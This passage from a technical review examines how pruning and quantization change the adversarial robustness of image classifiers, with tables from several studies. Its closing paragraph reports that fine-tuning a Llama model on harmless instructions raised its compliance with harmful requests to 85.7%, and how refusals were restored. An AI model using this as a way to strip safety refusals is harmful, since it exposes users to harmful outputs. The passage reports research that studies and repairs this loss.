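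Quantization can cause similar losses on images that change without an attacker. *Recti-Q* (2026) reports that 4-bit PTQ barely changed accuracy on ImageNet but reduced it on corrupted images and on images in unfamiliar styles. A compact vision transformer lost more than four points on sketches. These results are another reason not to judge a 4-bit model by clean accuracy alone.

### Lost guarantees

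The hardest result to reconcile with the others comes from Xu and Singh, who measured certified accuracy, another term for verified accuracy. Their main baseline was a CIFAR-10 network trained for verified robustness at 8/255. They compressed it in several ways:

| Version of the network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 52.38% | 35.13% |
| 50% of weights removed in each layer | 51.65% | 34.52% |
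| 70% of weights removed in each layer | 49.96% | 31.73% |
| 16-bit floating point | 45.35% | 12.11% |
| 8-bit integers | 42.18% | 1.12% |

Here pruning preserved robustness and quantization destroyed it. The pruning results agree with other evidence that removing weights can do little harm before fine-tuning. The quantization results are harder to explain, because converting to 16-bit floating point normally changes a weight by at most about 0.05% of its value, and Kuzmin and colleagues treat that format as generally free of accuracy loss. The seven-point drop in clean accuracy suggests that something besides ordinary weight rounding affected these networks.

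Xu and Singh do not report accuracy under attack with these figures, so some of the fall from 35.13% to 1.12% may come from failed proofs rather than successful attacks. They did show that training can protect the guarantee. When they trained a network against the worst small changes to its own weights, its certified accuracy fell only from 32.65% to 28.81% after conversion to 8-bit integers.

### Robustness that comes from hidden gradients

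Some errors instead make quantized models look more robust than they are. Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, studied the extreme case of quantization, in which every weight takes one of two values. Their standard ResNet-18 and VGG-16 with binary weights had 26.98% and 47.32% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, while the full-precision versions had almost none.

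Gupta and Ajanthan suspected that the attack was failing because it had no usable gradient. More attack steps did not help, and attacks generated on a full-precision network worked better than attacks generated directly on the binary one. When they rescaled the binary networks' outputs before computing the gradient, accuracy under PGD fell to 0.00% for both. Yu and colleagues use the same kind of correction.

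Adversarially trained networks can keep most of their full-precision robustness with only one bit per weight. Three versions of a binary ResNet-18 trained this way kept between 39% and 42% accuracy under the strongest attack that Gupta and Ajanthan tried on each, compared with 47% at full precision.

Claims that 8-bit quantization adds robustness need the same scrutiny. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) cites work by Costa and others in which 8-bit networks on small devices resisted some attacks better than full-precision networks. Those attacks relied on the network's outputs, so hidden gradients are a less likely explanation. However, the work reused existing attacks without adapting them to the hardware.

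### Attacks that carry over to the compressed model

In their 2026 study of networks that read brain signals, Rehman and Shafique tested whether 8-bit quantization only hides the gradients that attacks use. If it did, attacks made on the full-precision network should work better on the quantized one than direct attacks do. The two worked about equally well. The quantized version of EEGNet, one of the study's two networks, had 22.57% accuracy under direct PGD and 22.78% under attacks made on the original. The original had 22.83% under direct attack, so post-training quantization barely changed its robustness.

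The study's clearest difference between pruning and quantization was in how well attacks carried over from one network to another. Rehman and Shafique measured this with the ratio

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{transfer}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{direct}}},$$

where each $A$ is the target network's accuracy on clean inputs, on inputs attacked through the other network, or on inputs attacked directly. For the quantized EEGNet, with clean accuracy of 57.42%, this gives $(57.42 - 22.78)/(57.42 - 22.57) \approx 0.994$. A value of 1 means that the borrowed attack does as much damage as a direct one.

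| Network and compression | Original to compressed | Compressed to original | Similarity of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEGNet, 50% pruned and fine-tuned | 0.963 | 0.928 | 0.921 |
| EEGNet, 8-bit PTQ | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| ShallowConvNet, 50% pruned and fine-tuned | 0.897 | 0.904 | 0.901 |
| ShallowConvNet, 8-bit PTQ | 0.979 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The last column gives the cosine between the original and compressed networks' input gradients, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Quantization hardly turned the gradient, while pruning with fine-tuning turned it by about 23 to 26 degrees. The gradient of the 8-bit EEGNet trained with QAT also stayed close to the original's, with a cosine of 0.998. Clean fine-tuning therefore doesn't necessarily turn the gradient much in a standard model, which is already optimized for the ordinary loss. The study did not test pruning without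 fine-tuning, so its results don't show how much each step turned the gradient.

The pruned networks' lower transfer efficiency is a weak defence, because attacks built on the original network still did about 90% or more of the damage of direct attacks. The quantized networks offer even less protection against an attacker who has the full-precision model. Rehman and Shafique also ran the real 8-bit version of each network on an embedded Nvidia processor, and it gave the same answers as the simulated version on about 95% to 98% of inputs, both clean and attacked.

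## Can a pruned network be made robust by different fine-tuning?

If fine-tuning with the ordinary loss function causes most of the drop in robustness, fine-tuning on adversarial examples instead should make a pruned network robust again, and any remaining gap between it and the unpruned network should not widen as sparsity rises.

A ResNet-18 pruned by Thorsteinsson and colleagues regained almost all its robustness, but Barsbey and colleagues saw robustness fall faster than clean accuracy even when half of the fine-tuning images were adversarial. Methods designed to prune robust networks, some tested at up to 99% sparsity, provide more evidence.

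### Pruning during adversarial training

*Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* compares three ways to get a small robust network. One is to train a small network adversarially from scratch. Another is to train a large network adversarially, then prune and retrain it. The paper's own method prunes the large network while adversarial training is still running. It uses ADMM (the alternating direction method of multipliers), which keeps a sparse copy $z$ of the weights $\theta$ and repeats three steps:

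$$\theta \leftarrow \arg\min_\theta\; L_\varepsilon(\theta) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\,\|\theta - z + u\|^2, \qquad z \leftarrow \Pi_S(\theta + u), \qquad u \leftarrow u + \theta - z .$$

The first step trains on attacked images while pulling the weights $\theta$ toward the sparse copy, with a strength set by $\rho$. The second makes a new sparse copy by keeping the largest filters of $\theta + u$ and setting the rest to zero. The third adds the remaining difference between the weights and the copy to a running total $u$, so the pull on a filter outside the copy gets stronger each round. If the adversarial loss keeps that filter away from zero, $\theta + u$ grows until the filter re-enters the copy. Most filters should therefore be close to zero by the time pruning removes them, and the rest of the network has had time to adjust.

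The table gives clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for versions of ResNet-18 with fewer filters in every layer. The full network, trained adversarially, reached 82.71% clean accuracy and 49.31% robust accuracy.

| Filters kept per layer | Small network from scratch | Pruned afterwards, then retrained | Pruned during adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 77.26% / 47.28% | 80.79% / 46.40% | 81.83% / 48.00% |
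| 1 in 4 | 77.35% / 44.99% | 78.59% / 46.17% | 78.85% / 47.19% |
| 1 in 8 | 71.16% / 42.45% | 69.47% / 42.14% | 71.80% / 42.86% |
| 1 in 16 | 57.16% / 34.40% | 60.26% / 36.18% | 64.17% / 37.99% |

Pruning during training did best in every row, but the margin was clear only in the last row, where about 1 in 256 weights survive. When the starting network was only twice as wide as the final one, the timing of pruning made almost no difference. Pruning to the smallest size gave 37.90% robust accuracy when done during training and 38.05% when done afterwards.

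In these results, pruning reduced clean and robust accuracy in about equal proportion, which does not fit a structural account in which pruning harms robustness more. Under attack, the full network still correctly classified 60% of the images it got right without an attack. The share was 59% for the smallest network pruned during training, and between 57% and 61% for every network in the table. The attack was PGD with ten steps, so a stronger one might reveal a larger difference.

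The same paper also weakens the argument that small networks lack the capacity to be robust. On MNIST, adversarially training its smallest network from scratch gave 11.35% clean and robust accuracy, the same as labeling every digit a one. Nearly all combinations of seven initialization methods and three optimizers gave the same result. But pruning a network eight times as wide down to that size gave 97.31% clean and 92.16% robust accuracy, so the small network could represent a robust solution even though training from scratch rarely found one.

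### Learning which weights to keep

Small weights may matter more for robustness than for clean accuracy. Instead of pruning by magnitude, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, train the choice of weights directly on the adversarial loss:

$$\min_s\; L_\varepsilon\big(\theta \odot M(s,k)\big).$$

Here $s$ holds one importance score per weight, $M(s,k)$ is a mask with a 1 for each of the $k$ weights with the largest scores and a 0 for the others, and $\odot$ multiplies weights and mask entry by entry. The procedure has five steps:

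1. Train the full network adversarially.
2. Set each weight's score in proportion to the weight itself, so that the search starts from magnitude pruning.
3. Freeze the weights and train only the scores, for 20 epochs. For each batch, apply the current mask, attack the images using the masked network, and update all the scores to lower the loss.
4. Delete every weight outside the final mask.
5. Fine-tune the surviving weights on attacked images for 100 epochs, starting from their original values.

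In step 3, a mask entry has no useful gradient because it jumps between 0 and 1, so HYDRA computes the update as if the mask changed continuously with the score. A removed weight's score then rises when, according to the gradient, restoring the weight would lower the adversarial loss.

HYDRA's results depend heavily on its starting scores. It did worse than magnitude pruning at 90% sparsity when the scores were random, but better at every sparsity in the main comparison when they were based on the weights. That comparison used VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. The unpruned network had 82.7% clean and 51.9% robust accuracy.

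| Sparsity | Sparse network from scratch | Magnitude pruning | HYDRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74.7% / 45.6% | 78.8% / 47.7% | 80.5% / 49.5% |
| 95% | 71.5% / 42.3% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 78.9% / 48.7% |
| 99% | 34.4% / 24.6% | 63.2% / 34.1% | 73.2% / 41.7% |

All three methods trained on attacked images, so the differences between columns come from which weights survive and what values they start from. With the loss held fixed, a better choice of weights raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points at 90% sparsity and 7.6 points at 99%. The search added only about 10% to total training time.

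A gap between the pruned and unpruned networks remains, and it grows from 2.4 points to 10.2. At 95% sparsity, AutoAttack gave nearly the same results as PGD, with 48.3% for the unpruned network and 44.8% for the pruned one. The gap was smaller for WideResNet-28-10, a wider network with more weights to spare, which lost only 0.3 points at 90% sparsity.

Removing filters did more harm. When Sehwag and colleagues removed half of VGG16's filters, robust accuracy fell from about 51% to 34.7% with magnitude pruning and to 38.0% with HYDRA, even after adversarial fine-tuning.

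An appendix to *HYDRA* reports that sparsity hurts robustness more than clean accuracy. For a small network trained from scratch at 75% sparsity, robust accuracy with adversarial training was 0.74 times that of the dense version, while clean accuracy with ordinary training was 0.92 times that of the dense version. Because the two figures come from differently trained networks, the comparison suggests that learning to resist attacks takes more weights than ordinary classification does, but it doesn't show that a given sparse network loses robustness before clean accuracy.

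### How much elaborate methods gain over simple ones

By 2024 the published scores of such methods were hard to compare because there were so many methods and they had been tested in such different ways. In *Adversarial Pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) counted 26 methods and used AutoAttack at 8/255 to retest those with usable code. On CIFAR-10, the new scores were 1.7 to 6.4 points lower than those the original papers had measured with PGD.

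The table gives robust accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after the removal of single weights.

| Method | Unpruned | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | – | 39.69% | 37.57% | 30.04% |
| Magnitude pruning with LAMP | – | 42.19% | 39.94% | 36.98% |
| HYDRA | 46.92% | 43.34% | 42.45% | 38.80% |
| HARP | 49.48% | 45.40% | 45.69% | 45.50% |
| FlyingBird | – | 46.49% | 46.10% | 42.02% |

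LAMP is a formula that gives each layer its own sparsity without extra training. At 99% sparsity, it improved magnitude pruning by almost 7 points and brought it within 2 points of HYDRA, which prunes every layer equally. HARP learns importance scores as HYDRA does, but also learns how much to prune from each layer. FlyingBird removes and restores weights throughout adversarial training and also adjusts each layer's sparsity.

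Piras and colleagues suspect that this layer-by-layer freedom explains why HARP and FlyingBird lead. If so, part of the damage from uniform pruning comes from making a few layers too thin, and fine-tuning cannot put back the missing connections. However, the methods started from different robust networks, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. The ranking also depends on the attack limit. FlyingBird led only near 8/255, while HARP did best against smaller changes and HYDRA against larger ones.

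HARP's results are the hardest to reconcile with the structural explanation. At 90% sparsity, robust accuracy was about 4 points below the unpruned network's. It was no lower at 99% sparsity, where the network had only a tenth as many weights as at 90%. Clean accuracy was 83%, slightly above the unpruned network's 81.3%.

Removing whole filters need not harm robustness much more than removing individual weights. TwinRep writes each weight as the product of two trained numbers, which shrinks the weights during adversarial training. It kept 45.58% robust accuracy at 50% filter sparsity and 44.30% at 90%. The structural account may partly explain this result, since smaller weights tend to mean smaller operator norms, but the benchmark did not measure norms.

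### Where a gap remains

A tiny change in the scores can swap many weights in or out of the mask. Before each update, *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore shifts the scores slightly in the direction that most raises the adversarial loss, and computes the update at the shifted scores. This favours masks that stay good when the scores change slightly. S2AP can be added to HARP or HYDRA, and it applies the same idea to the weights during adversarial fine-tuning.

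These are the clean and robust accuracies for HARP with S2AP, under AutoAttack:

| Sparsity | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81.36% / 50.10% | 62.42% / 34.60% |
| 90% | 82.10% / 50.34% | 55.00% / 25.61% |
| 95% | 82.68% / 49.50% | 43.85% / 22.07% |
| 99% | 81.46% / 42.98% | 34.18% / 15.75% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy hardly changed up to 95% sparsity, then fell by 6.5 points at 99% while clean accuracy fell by only about one. The structural explanation predicts this selective drop in robustness, but too little capacity would also produce it. The ordinary training loss can't be the cause, because every stage of training used attacked images. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, robust accuracy fell earlier, by 9 points between 80% and 90% sparsity, but clean accuracy fell by 7, so most of the damage there was not specific to robustness.

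S2AP contributed little to these figures. On CIFAR-10, it added about one point to HARP's robust accuracy on ResNet-18. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, it usually helped, but in one case it lowered HYDRA's robust accuracy by 5 points.

Training settings can matter more than the pruning method. HARP without S2AP scored 45.40% at 90% sparsity in the 2024 benchmark and 49.47% in the 2025 experiments, with the same architecture, data and attack. The benchmark's 4-point gap at 90% was therefore not an inevitable result of sparsity. At 99%, the 2025 score of 42.24% was lower than the benchmark's, so the gap may grow with sparsity even though it did not appear to in the benchmark.

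Piras and colleagues also measured the networks before fine-tuning, when HARP had chosen the mask but had not changed any surviving weight. The ResNet-18 already had 49.04% robust accuracy at 95% sparsity, and fine-tuning left it at 48.29%. At 99% sparsity, fine-tuning added only about one percentage point. A robust network can thus contain a robust subnetwork with a twentieth of its weights, and when pruning finds one, fine-tuning adds little. Adversarial fine-tuning helped VGG16 much more, raising its robust accuracy at 99% sparsity from 24.22% to 41.38%.

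### Copying a robust teacher

The soft-label method of Jian and colleagues avoids the cost of attacking every batch. The original robust network acts as a teacher, and the loss measures how far the pruned network's outputs $h$ are from the teacher's outputs $T$ on clean images:

$$\tau^2\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(h^\tau(x),\, T^\tau(x)\big)\Big].$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. The superscript means that the method divides each network's outputs by a temperature $\tau$ before turning them into probabilities. Suppose there are only two classes, and the teacher outputs 4 for "cat" and 2 for "dog". The probability of "dog" is 12% at temperature 1 and 27% at temperature 2. A higher temperature therefore gives more weight to how the teacher ranks the wrong answers, which is information that the ordinary label "cat" doesn't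 contain.

Each update requires one extra pass through the teacher. Jian and colleagues report that adversarial pruning methods took four to seven times as long to reach similar robustness.

The saving has a drawback at high sparsity. In the 2024 benchmark, Piras and colleagues tested this method alongside RADMM, which trains on attacked images. Both use ADMM and prune every layer of ResNet-18 equally.

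| Method | Unpruned | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher matching, clean images | 81.30% / 49.48% | 83.29% / 45.35% | 82.58% / 41.25% | 76.33% / 28.95% |
| RADMM, attacked images | 79.06% / 44.42% | 80.54% / 43.68% | 79.33% / 42.56% | 71.17% / 37.21% |

At 90% sparsity, teacher matching was as robust as HARP. At 99%, it had lost 20 points of robust accuracy but only 5 of clean accuracy, and RADMM finished 8 points ahead despite starting from a less robust network. On VGG16, accuracy with teacher matching fell sharply even at 90% sparsity, from 80.18% before pruning to 67.50% on clean inputs and from 45.09% to 30.49% on adversarial ones.

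A likely reason is that the teacher's outputs on clean images give no direct information about how the pruned network should respond to attacked ones. A network with plenty of weights can stay close to the teacher on both kinds of image, but one with few weights left can match the clean outputs in ways that are easy to attack. This loss of robustness looks structural because it grows with sparsity, yet changing the training images prevents much of it. The two explanations therefore overlap, because what the loss trains the network to do matters more as fewer weights survive.

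### Is the robustness erased or only unused?

Adversarial fine-tuning often restores robustness within a few epochs. Networks that were never robust can gain robustness about as quickly, so fast recovery alone does not show that the robust features remain in the network, unused, after standard fine-tuning.

Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, trained a three-layer network on clean MNIST digits for ten epochs, then on clean and attacked digits for five more. It reached 91.17% accuracy under 40-step PGD with a limit of 0.3. After pruning and retraining, this accuracy stayed between about 90% and 92% at every sparsity up to 80%. Standard MNIST networks in *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* scored 0% under the same kind of attack. MNIST is an easy task, but five epochs were enough there to make a cleanly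 trained network robust, so quick recovery after pruning doesn't by itself show that any robustness survived.

A better test would leave the weights unchanged. In one of the *HYDRA* experiments, Sehwag and colleagues searched a standard VGG16 with 95.0% clean and 0% robust accuracy for a robust subnetwork. They trained only the mask, removed half the weights and did no fine-tuning. The subnetwork had 43.5% robust accuracy, compared with 51.9% for the full adversarially trained network. One could read this as evidence that ordinary training produces robust features, but that fragile features outweigh them in the finished network.

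Searching for a mask is itself a powerful form of training, though. VGG16 has about 15 million weights, which allow an enormous number of possible masks, and the search used attacked images to choose among them. Another method in the 2024 benchmark, RST, searches for robust subnetworks in untrained networks with random weights. On VGG16 at 90% sparsity, it reached 75.81% clean accuracy and 26.99% under AutoAttack. Finding a robust subnetwork therefore doesn't prove that the network had robust features before the search.

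Researchers could test whether a pruned robust network retains anything from its robust training after standard fine-tuning by comparing it with a control, a pruned standard network with the same mask and clean accuracy. Both networks would get the same few steps of adversarial fine-tuning. If the once-robust network gained robustness faster, something from its robust training must have survived. Running HYDRA's mask search on both networks would test the same question without changing any weights. None of the pruning studies discussed here includes either comparison, so the question remains open.

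In related research on language models, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often chat models complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless instructions. In one version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 100 harmless examples raised that rate from 0% to 85.7%. Training on ten examples of refusals brought it back to 0%, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. As with images, quick relearning doesn't show whether the ability was erased or just unused, but two other results needed no retraining. In another version of the model, starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. Copying the final layer's activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. These results suggest that the ability was unused rather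 than erased. However, refusing harmful requests is a different property from resisting small changes to an image, and Guo and colleagues did not prune their models, so their results can't show what survives pruning and retraining, even in a language model.
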